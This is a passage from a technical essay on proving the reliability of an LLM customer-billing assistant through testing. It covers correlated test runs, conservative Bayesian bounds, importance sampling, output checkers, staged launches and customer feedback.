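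These two numbers also fix the chance of a failure after a success. If that chance is *q*, the overall failure rate stays at *x* only if *x* = *xL* + (1 − *x*)*q*, so *q* = (1 − *L*)*x*/(1 − *x*). For a clean record, the first run must succeed and each later run must succeed after a success. The probability of *n* successes is therefore

$$(1-x)\left[1-\frac{(1-L)\,x}{1-x}\right]^{n-1}.$$

If *L* = *x*, a failure does not change the probability that the next run fails, and the formula reduces to the usual (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If *L* is larger than *x*, failures cluster. If *L* = 1, every run has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of seeing no failures is 1 − *x* however long the test is.

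For an assistant with a pfd of exactly 1%, the limit in the company's claim, the formula gives:

| *L* | Average length of a burst of failures | Chance of 299 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 591 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% | 2,956 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 96% | 29,558 |
| 1 | endless | 99% | no number is enough |

With *L* at 0.5, failures arrive in bursts of two on average, so the same failure rate produces half as many bursts as independent failures would. Fewer bursts make a failure-free record more likely by chance, so the company needs about twice as many runs.

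Values near 1 are possible. Suppose one in fifty restarts of the assistant loads the wrong tariff table, making every answer wrong until the next restart. The pfd is 2%, but a test carried out between two restarts has a 98% chance of showing no failures, whether it has 30 runs or 30,000.

### A worst case over failure rates and correlations

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) built this model into conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor starts with a complete, continuous prior for the pfd. She then gives her probabilities that successive runs are negatively correlated (*L* below *x*) and that they are positively correlated (*L* above *x*), and assigns the remaining probability to independence. She doesn't have to say how strong the correlation would be or which failure rates it would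 go with.

The worst joint prior fills in those details. It gives the positive correlation to systems that miss the bound and sets *L* to 1, which makes their clean records as likely as possible. It gives the negative correlation to systems that meet the bound and sets *L* to 0, which makes their clean records as unlikely as possible. (The theorem assumes that the prior leaves enough probability on each side of the bound to do this.)

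Leaving out the negative correlation, which hardly matters, the worst-case confidence after *n* clean runs is

$$\frac{G}{G+B+D},$$

where

- *G* is the integral of (1 − *x*)ⁿ over the prior for systems that meet the bound;
- *B* is the same integral for systems that miss the bound and have independent runs;
- *D* is the integral of (1 − *x*) for systems that miss the bound and have *L* = 1.

Salako and Zhao illustrate the theorem with a bound of 1 in 10,000 and three assessors. Each has a beta prior with a mean of 1 in 10,000, and their prior confidence in the bound is 60%, 63% and 83%. All three have 5% doubt in each direction. For the second assessor, the formula gives these results:

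| Clean runs | Confidence if runs are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 78% | 73% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

The two columns stay close at first and then separate. Worst-case confidence peaks at about 83% and then falls towards zero, while confidence calculated by assuming independence approaches certainty. The other two assessors' worst-case confidence follows the same pattern, peaking at about 76% and 93%. All three peaks come after roughly 20,000 to 30,000 clean runs, and none reaches 95%. The most confident assessor's two curves stay close longest.

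### Why more successes can lower confidence

The terms *G* and *B* shrink as the test gets longer, because any system with independent runs and a pfd above zero eventually fails. *B* shrinks faster, so confidence rises at first, but *D* stays at about 5%. A system with independent runs and a pfd of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has only a 0.005% chance of completing a million runs without failure, but a system that misses the bound and has *L* = 1 can have a 99.99% chance. In their theorem, Salako and Zhao prove that worst-case confidence tends to zero as the test gets longer whenever the doubt about positive correlation is greater than zero.

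In conservative inference, doubt about independence also covers the possibility that the test demands were too easy or that the judge missed failures. In either case, a poor system would produce a long record with no observed failures, just as it would if its failures were strongly clustered. The follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, cites Littlewood and Wright's *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (2007) as earlier work in which favourable test evidence undermines confidence.

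Negative correlation has almost no effect. At a pfd of 1%, *L* can fall only from 0.01 to 0, which reduces the required number of clean runs from 299 to 296. Salako and Zhao suggest that negative correlation might arise if testers scattered difficult demands among easy ones, so that successes usually followed a failure. A long record without failures is evidence against such a pattern.

The company can check this with its own partial prior of 50% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.5%. Even if all of that 50% is assigned to systems with *L* = 0, the number of clean runs needed rises only from 585 to 588.

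### Partial priors and other measures

The first paper requires a full prior for the pfd, which the company doesn't have. The follow-up replaces it with the kind of statement used earlier, a confidence *t* that the pfd is at most *e*. With a doubt *d* about positive correlation and none about negative correlation, the worst-case confidence after *n* clean runs is

$$\frac{t(1-e)^n}{t(1-e)^n+(1-t-d)(1-b)^n+d(1-b)},$$

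provided that *d* is no larger than 1 − *t*. For the company's belief and 5% doubt, this gives:

| Clean runs | No doubt about independence | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 59% |
| 220 | 75% | 63% |
| 299 | 82% | 61% |
| 585 | 95% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 6% |

The 585 clean runs that were supposed to establish the claim leave the company less confident than it was before testing.

The follow-up also broadens what counts as a run, which can be the response to one demand or one mile driven by a self-driving car. The same theorems can therefore bound the probability of a fatal accident per mile. The paper recommends using the probability of future failure-free operation when the failure probability changes over time, but leaves that measure for later work.

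If the system may be fault-free, confidence levels off instead of falling, because a perfect system can produce a clean record of any length. The ceiling is *t*/(*t* + (1 − *b*)*d*), where *t* is now the confidence in fault-freeness. In the paper's reactor example, *t* is 70%, so with 5% doubt, confidence could never exceed about 93%. More clean runs cannot help at that point, because a perfect system and a perfectly correlated one would both keep succeeding.

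Small doubts about independence can greatly loosen the bound. One assessor in the paper has a favourable belief that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. After 100,000 clean runs, her 99% bound is 0.000047 if she is certain of independence. If she has a 0.35% doubt, the reported bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Accepting a looser bound hardly helps her, because a system that fails on 10% of demands with *L* = 1 still has a 90% chance of a clean record.

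The way an assessor expresses doubt about independence also affects her confidence in the system. The paper compares an assessor who gives "independent and failure-free" runs the highest probability her other beliefs allow with a sceptic who gives them the lowest. At first, the sceptic is more confident in the system. To make independent, failure-free runs improbable, she has to assign her belief in independence to systems that fail often, and a few successful runs rule those systems out. In the paper's example, the sceptic becomes the less confident of the two after roughly 40,000 runs.

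### When a failure raises confidence

A system with *L* = 1 either fails on every run or never fails, so a record with both successes and failures rules out *L* = 1. An assessor can therefore be more confident after seeing some failures than after seeing none. For example, suppose the company is again certain that the pfd is at least 0.1% and has the same 5% doubt. The worst-case confidence in the 1% claim is then 89% if one run in the middle of a series of 724 fails, but only 21% if all 724 succeed.

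Further successes do not always bring confidence close to certainty after that, although the paper says they do and its plots for self-driving cars show such a rise. The company's confidence never gets much above 89%, and it falls to 14% if the assistant reaches 2,000 runs with still only one failure. Although *L* = 1 is now impossible, values slightly below 1 remain possible. They explain a single failure among 2,000 runs better than independent runs with a pfd of 0.5%, which would produce ten failures on average.

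Failures in a row require more testing than isolated ones, but either pattern can make testing futile. If the failures are isolated and the doubt about positive correlation is at least *t*, the worst prior can put all the favourable belief on systems with *L* = 1, which cannot fail in isolation. Confidence is then zero after any number of successes. The same happens after consecutive failures if the doubt about negative correlation is at least *t*, because a system with *L* = 0 never fails twice in a row.

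### Whether the fall is a warning or an artefact

The effect also appears in ordinary Bayesian calculations that involve no worst case, so it is not just an artefact of allowing *L* = 1. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider a Roman pot found in Britain that may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, but in 1% of pots, contamination makes the test come out positive 90% of the time regardless of origin. If every result is positive, the probability of British origin rises until the fifth test and then falls, because such agreement is more likely if the pot is contaminated.

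In that example, confidence falls back to the 50% it started from, not to zero. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80%. Contamination makes the test uninformative, so the assessor should keep her prior belief about contaminated pots.

The same reasoning applies to the company. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its test procedure would record no failures whatever the assistant did, and that this is equally likely for good and bad assistants. Confidence in the 1% claim then peaks at 73% after about 340 clean runs and falls back toward 50% as clean runs continue. The worst prior instead assigns the whole 5% to assistants that miss the 1% bound, so confidence peaks at 63% and then falls toward zero.

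A fall in confidence is therefore a sound warning, but a fall to zero depends on assumptions that the company may not share. A bug that stops the judge from recording failures has no obvious reason to occur only when the assistant is bad, unlike the restart fault in the tariff example, which itself makes the assistant miss the bound.

The partial prior exaggerates the fall further because it puts all the favourable belief at a pfd of exactly 0.5%. An assistant with that pfd has only a 0.7% chance of 1,000 independent clean runs. A real assessor who saw 1,000 clean runs would probably conclude that the pfd was well below 0.5%, but her stated belief is only consistent with that conclusion and doesn't support it. If she can defend some belief in much lower failure rates, the fall comes later.

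*L* = 1 is so damaging because no amount of testing can provide evidence against it. Gunn and colleagues find that if a contaminated test still carries a little information, confidence falls for a while and then climbs back towards certainty. A limit on *L* has a similar effect. Long clean records favour the claim only if systems at the bound start bursts of failures more often than the favoured systems fail, which roughly means that *b*(1 − *L*) must exceed *e*.

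Suppose a company is 50% confident that the pfd is at most 0.1% and sees a 5% chance that runs are positively correlated. With no limit on *L*, its worst-case confidence in the 1% claim never exceeds about 85%. If it can rule out values of *L* above 0.5, it reaches 95% confidence after 374 clean runs, compared with 326 if it were certain that runs are independent. If it can only rule out values above 0.8, it needs about 660 clean runs.

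### What the model leaves out for LLM systems

In the Klotz model, each outcome depends only on the one before it, so the correlation between two runs fades as they get further apart. Many causes of correlation in LLM systems, such as a shared request or document, do not depend on distance. For example, if each of the 30 requests always passes or always fails, running each one ten times gives no more evidence than running each once. But if the testers shuffle the 300 runs, two neighbouring runs share a request only 3% of the time. The correlation between neighbours is then about 0.03, and an analyst who fitted the Klotz model would find the runs almost independent.

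The model also keeps *x* and *L* constant, so it cannot represent software updates or stressful conditions that return at certain times, as Salako and Zhao point out. For example, an assistant whose search service slows down every Monday morning has both a changing failure rate and correlated failures. The model uses one parameter for how strongly failures cluster and how strongly successes cluster, and it treats all failures alike. The first paper's theorem covers only records without failures, though the follow-up removes that restriction.

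Salako and Muhammad note that whether a prior is conservative depends on the statistical model as well as the claim. The worst case within the Klotz model is therefore not the worst case among all the ways an LLM system's runs might be correlated. Salako and Zhao recommend that an assessor who doubts the Klotz model move to a more general one, but each more general model adds parameters that the assessor must hold beliefs about.

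The correlation is hard to estimate from data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies estimating dependence parameters from rare failures as the main challenge for such models. For dependence between the components of an agent system, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* finds that a certificate based on a fitted dependence model can miss the true reliability entirely, and that more data does not fix this.

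### Evidence that can justify independence

The best argument for independence is how the company runs the test. Independence follows from the design if the company draws a fresh request from the operational profile for every run, resets everything the previous run could have changed, and keeps the system and its surroundings fixed. Salako and Zhao also consider independence a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and both the software and its environment return to their initial state between demands.

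The remaining doubt is then mostly about whether the procedure worked as intended, and different precautions address different parts of it:

| Reason for a misleading clean record | Precaution that addresses it | What that precaution leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State carried over from earlier runs | Reset or restart before each run | Faults shared by all runs |
| Repeated or related requests | Fresh sampling from the operational profile | Errors in the profile itself |
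| Similar requests tested in batches | Random order | Requests that are too easy |
| Faults that last for hours or days | Runs spread over many days and restarts | Faults that did not occur in that period |
| A judge that misses failures | Known failures planted among the test conversations | Kinds of failure nobody planted |

In the tariff example, one long session would probably miss the fault. Restarting the assistant before each run makes the fault appear as an ordinary 2% failure rate, which 299 runs would almost certainly detect. Shuffling the requests within one session would not help.

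The company can also look for clustering in minor failures, which are more common than serious ones. If about 30 of 600 conversations (5%) contain an unhelpful but harmless answer, one would directly follow another only once or twice if runs were independent, but about 15 times if *L* were 0.5. Klotz notes that the best unbiased test of independence in this model counts the unbroken stretches of equal outcomes. The test cannot detect dependence in a clean record, which is always a single stretch, but it works on the minor failures. The result supports a limit on *L* for serious failures only if serious and minor failures cluster in similar ways, and the test cannot detect the shuffled repeats described above.

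The prior belief about the pfd affects how small the doubt must be. With no limit on *L*, a company that is 50% confident in a pfd of at most 0.1% can reach 95% worst-case confidence in the 1% claim only if its doubt about positive correlation is below about 1.3%. If it is instead 50% confident in a pfd of at most 0.5%, the doubt must be below about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. I doubt anyone could defend so small a probability that something is wrong with a test procedure. In that case, the company would do better to look for evidence that limits *L* or supports a lower failure rate.

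## How a stronger claim can be supported with fewer runs

Suppose the billing company wants to tighten its claimed limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. With plain testing, the number of failure-free runs it needs rises from 299 to 2,995, and an expert may have to read each one. A strong prior belief can lower that number if the company can justify the belief. The company can also test failure-prone requests more often, add a check on the assistant's output, or gather evidence during a limited launch. Each method needs fewer runs because it assumes something that the extra runs would have tested.

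### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw requests from a distribution *Q* that favours likely failures, then correct for this with weights. If request *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in actual use and *Q*(*x*) in the test, each failure on *x* counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) failures:

$$\widehat{\text{pfd}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose the company makes 1,000 runs and gives contract changes six times their normal share:

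| Request | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures seen | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice question | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Dispute | 25% | 30% | 0.83 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Contract change | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 30 | 5 |

Although 3.4% of the test runs failed, the weighted failures add up to 9.25, so the estimated failure rate is 0.925%, close to the true 0.89%. Plain sampling would need almost 1,700 runs for the same precision.

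Reducing the number of runs further requires a more lopsided test, which is risky. Suppose the company believes that only contract changes cause serious failures and tests nothing else. About 100 of its 1,000 runs fail, each with a weight of 0.05, so the estimate is 0.5% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.58%. Both are too low because the test missed every failure on invoices and disputes. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

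Testing only a few invoice questions does not solve the problem. If they make up 1% of the test, each invoice failure has a weight of 70. Ten invoice runs have only a 2% chance of including a failure, and one failure would add seven percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is therefore right on average but nearly always too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage.

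If no run fails, the estimator gives zero with a standard error of zero, so this case needs a different argument. Suppose the company can show that contract changes cause at least half of all serious failures. To claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, it then has to show that the system fails on at most 1% of contract changes, which takes 299 clean runs instead of 2,995. But if contract changes cause only a tenth of the failures, those 299 runs support a bound of only 0.5%.

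### Rare failures on arithmetic templates

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used importance sampling to measure rare mistakes in school arithmetic. They wrote nine problem templates with variable names and numbers, and each template produces about 100,000 problems. In one, somebody juggles some balls, a fraction of the balls are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. The researchers knew *P* exactly because every combination of values was equally likely, and they had a formula for the right answer.

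The experiments tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each run, a model answered one problem several times, and the run failed if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. Failures clustered on particular values. On the juggling template, about 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water term in the ratio was 1, where it tended to convert units without justification.

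The cross-entropy method finds such values automatically. It starts by sampling all values equally, then makes the values that appear in failures more likely. Kim and colleagues repeated this for ten rounds, moving a tenth of the way towards the new distribution each time. They then mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution. With 10%, no weight can exceed ten, which limits the damage if the search misses a group of failures.

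They measured the saving as the number of runs that uniform sampling needs for an equally narrow interval, divided by the number that importance sampling needs, including the search. With 10% of the original distribution mixed in, some of the savings were:

| Model and template | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, length of fish | 3.7× | 6.5× | 16.4× |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 1.1× | 2.8× | 156.2× |
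| Gemini, popcorn | 1.1× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| gpt-oss, juggling | not reported | 2.9× | 2.8× |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional, since the median saving over the 17 model–template pairs in this setting was about 4.6-fold with the most votes tested for each model. Across all settings, savings ranged from 0.95-fold, a slight loss, to 156-fold. More votes usually helped because they removed occasional mistakes and left consistent ones. Gemini's mistakes on the popcorn template were more common and more spread out, so there was little to gain.

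The estimates distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On the fish template with 16 votes, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. The paper's title refers to five nines, a failure rate of at most 0.001%, but the lowest rate measured from actual failures was 0.017%, or 17 times that limit. The search also needs failures to learn from. The researchers left nine model–template pairs out of the savings comparison because no failures appeared.

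Kim and colleagues tested their intervals under more favourable conditions than a company would have. They repeated each estimate 100 times, with a 99% interval each time, and reported it only if at least 98 of the intervals contained the true rate. Intervals with a real coverage of 96% would still pass this check 23% of the time. A company doesn't know the true rate, so it couldn't filter its estimates this way. Kim and colleagues also calculated the savings using the best search size for each precision, which a company would have to guess.

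To save computation, the researchers stored 16 to 40 answers per problem and drew the votes from those. The bound of 5.3 failures per million for pairs without failures therefore comes from a million draws on stored answers. For Qwen with 16 answers per vote, the stored answers provide only one vote per problem without reuse, or about 100,000 in total, which support a bound of 53 per million at the same confidence. Each vote also counts as one run however many answers it uses, which leaves the savings ratio unchanged but understates the computation required.

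The method will suit some enterprise tasks better than others. A company could use it to test whether a system correctly calculates the charges for a mid-month contract change, with dates, tariffs and discounts as the parameters and their frequencies taken from customer records. It is harder to apply to free conversation, because nobody can write down the probability of each message, no formula gives the correct answers, and failures may not depend on a few known parameters. Kim and colleagues also expect the method to save fewer runs without majority voting, and a customer normally gets an answer from a single run.

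A related approach reduces the number of answers that must be sampled for each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 1,000 importance-sampled answers per prompt and got estimates of harmful output close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The company still needs to test enough different requests.

### Choosing which conversations to read

If simulating conversations takes much less effort than reading them, the company can simulate 20,000 and use a risk score, such as the model's own uncertainty, to help choose which ones an expert reads. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends dividing the outputs into groups by confidence and reading a random sample from each. The estimate is then valid even if the score is inaccurate, though a better score reduces the reading needed. Reading only the 1,000 riskiest conversations would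 not be enough, even if all of them were fine, because nobody would have checked the other 19,000.

Even a good score may reduce the reading only modestly. Suppose 0.5% of conversations fail, and the riskiest tenth contains 80% of the failures. Even with the best split, which puts about 40% of the reading in that tenth, the number of conversations the expert must read for a given precision only halves. The other 90% still needs a large sample because the remaining failures are spread thinly over it.

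*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of choosing outputs to label, using DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 labels on the largest dataset, simple random sampling found about 22 mistakes, while three methods guided by the model's confidence found 76 to 79. But random sampling was among the most accurate methods for estimating the error rate, and one of the three confidence-guided methods, a form of stratified sampling, had the largest estimation errors overall.

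The number of failures found can also be misleading. One method could pick the same review more than once, so with 800 labels it recorded 350 mistakes on a dataset that contains only about 141. The model was wrong on 8% to 11% of reviews, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures in generated text.

Guided selection has worked on rarer events in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that a risk score increased the share of violations among labelled items by a factor of 6 to 11. In simulations, the reweighted estimates became noisier but not biased when the score deteriorated, and they got worse when sampling favoured high scores too strongly. Reweighting is essential because a plain average over deliberately chosen outputs is biased, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025)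 explains.

### Why a second check does not multiply the reliability

The company could add a second model or a human reviewer who checks each answer. If the assistant fails in 1% of conversations and the checker misses 5% of wrong answers, it is tempting to conclude that only 0.05% of conversations go wrong. But requests that are hard for the assistant are often hard for the checker too. Suppose 10% of requests are hard:

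| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant fails | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1% |
| Checker would miss a wrong answer | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Both | 0.001% | 3.7% | 0.37% |

The combined failure rate is 0.37%, about seven times the product. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula, which adds the covariance between the two failure probabilities across demands to their product. In this example the covariance is 0.32 percentage points, far larger than the product.

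The company would need many runs to measure how often the checker misses the assistant's actual failures, because those failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the checker misses at most 10% of them takes 29 failures, all caught. An assistant that fails in 0.5% of conversations produces 29 failures in about 5,800 runs. Testing the assistant and checker as one system would take fewer runs, since the 0.1% claim needs 2,995 clean runs.

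### A check that may be perfect

Multiplication does work if the check is simple enough that it may never fail. At Sizewell B, nobody could plausibly claim that the complex protection software was free of faults, but someone might have been able to claim this about the simpler hardware backup.

Littlewood and Rushby use two numbers. One is the main system's pfd. The other is the probability that the check is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The whole system can fail only if the main system fails and the check is imperfect. To be conservative, they assume that an imperfect check fails every time the main system does. Whether the check is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so, once both probabilities are known, learning that it is imperfect says nothing about whether the main system will fail on this demand. Therefore

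$$P(\text{system fails})\le \text{pfd}_{\text{main}}\times P(\text{check is imperfect}).$$

Assessors don't know either number exactly, and their doubts about the two may be related. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, use an earlier result that allows for this by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Suppose the company starts with a uniform prior and sees 367 clean runs, which give 97.5% confidence that the assistant's pfd is at most 1%. If it is also 97.5% confident that the check has at most a 10% chance of being imperfect, it can be 95% confident that the combined probability of failure is at most 0.1%. Supporting the same claim by testing the whole system would take 2,994 clean runs with the same prior.

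However, that 0.1% is an average that allows for the check being imperfect. A perfect check stops every failure, but an imperfect one might stop none, which leaves a failure rate of up to 1%. The 0.1% therefore applies to the chance that the next conversation fails. To be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all this assistant's conversations fail, the company would need to be about 95% confident that its check is perfect.

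Perfection here means fault-freeness, and the same kinds of evidence support it: thorough verification, or similar products from the same development process. Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors never know for certain that those earlier products were perfect, only that they ran for a long time without failing. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a check that is only "quasi-perfect", or close enough to perfect for practical purposes.

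A second LLM or a human reviewer is too complex for such a claim. A short program that compares every amount in an answer with the customer's bill could qualify, but only for failures it can detect. It would miss an error stated without an amount, such as "your bill should stay about the same". The company could cover more failures by letting the assistant state amounts only through fields that the program fills in, and by sending all other billing advice to staff. If the check covers only half of the serious failures, the company still needs the usual number of runs to support a claim about the other half.

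The check must also be independent of the assistant's mistakes. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power because fuel was not reaching their tanks. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend monitoring the safety property itself. For the billing company, this means checking amounts against the current tariff instead of the passage the assistant retrieved, and preventing the assistant from overriding the result.

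A wrong tariff table would make both the assistant and the check fail. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for such shared causes. With 1 in 100,000 for shared causes, 1 in 1,000 for the main system's pfd and 1 in 100 for an imperfect check, the total probability of failure is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from the shared causes, and improving the check would not reduce that half. If the check also wrongly blocks 10% of good answers, staff must handle about 100 extra conversations in a week of 1,000.

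### Evidence from a limited launch

A company can start with a small group of customers and have staff approve every answer before it is sent. These conversations are real demands, with real wording and live retrieval, so each one that a judge assesses counts as a run. This saves preparation work, but staff still have to read the conversations. The company also assumes that the first customers resemble later ones.

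Staff corrections can hide what the assistant would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem in self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. The company should therefore judge the assistant's original draft and keep it in the log. It should also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad find that logs without such detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

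Early operating experience is valuable because, as in the Sizewell B argument, a small doubt about safety can account for most of the risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), the probability of an accident is very likely 1 in 10 million per mission, but a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100 raises the average to about 1 in 1,000. Safe operation under close monitoring makes the 1-in-100 case less likely.

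Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how quickly a launch can grow on this basis. The assessor states only her prior confidence that the system will never cause a particular kind of accident. After a period without one, the worst-case probability of a further accident-free period depends on that confidence and on how long the next period is compared with the past:

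| Future use compared with past use | Prior confidence needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times | 86% | 93% | 99% |

This approach suits failures the company wants to avoid entirely, such as disclosing another customer's data. If the company is 82% confident before testing that its access check is perfect, and it then sees no disclosures in 2,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident that the next 2,000 will have none either. If it starts out 92% confident, the same test result lets it be 95% confident about the next 10,000. Most of the assurance for long periods therefore comes from the prior.

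This allowance runs out sooner when use is growing. With constant traffic and 92% prior confidence, one month without failures covers the next five months. If traffic has grown steadily from zero and keeps growing at the same rate, that month covers only about the next month and a half.

Nobody can claim a zero failure rate for the assistant as a whole. Bishop and colleagues also consider a belief that the rate is very low rather than zero, but this helps only for limited periods. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of no failure is 99% over 1,000 conversations but only 37% over 100,000. Their argument also requires the system and its use to stay the same, and it no longer holds after a single accident.

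Evidence from the first group of customers may add little once the setting changes. In a self-driving example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean scenarios in a new setting give 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9%, even though the new setting has fewer adverse scenarios.

### Why customer feedback is a weak substitute

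Once staff stop reviewing every answer, the company cannot safely count conversations without complaints as successes, because a customer may not notice a plausible but wrong bill. If customers report 5% of serious failures, 10,000 conversations without a complaint support an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of serious failures. If they report 1%, the bound is 3%. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, the lack of complaints is no evidence of how often it happens. The company cannot learn the reporting rate from the complaints alone.

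Ratings from the few customers who choose to respond have the same weakness. If 2% of customers leave a rating and every rating is positive, the ratings alone are compatible with failures in up to 98% of conversations. A random sample of 299 judged conversations is much stronger evidence than thousands of voluntary ratings.

Complaints can still help a company find faults to repair, even when they don't reduce the amount of reading needed to support a claim. Suppose customers complain about 200 of 10,000 conversations, and reviewers confirm 20 serious failures among them. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all 10,000 conversations failed, the reviewers must also read about 366 of the other 9,800, chosen at random, and find no failures.
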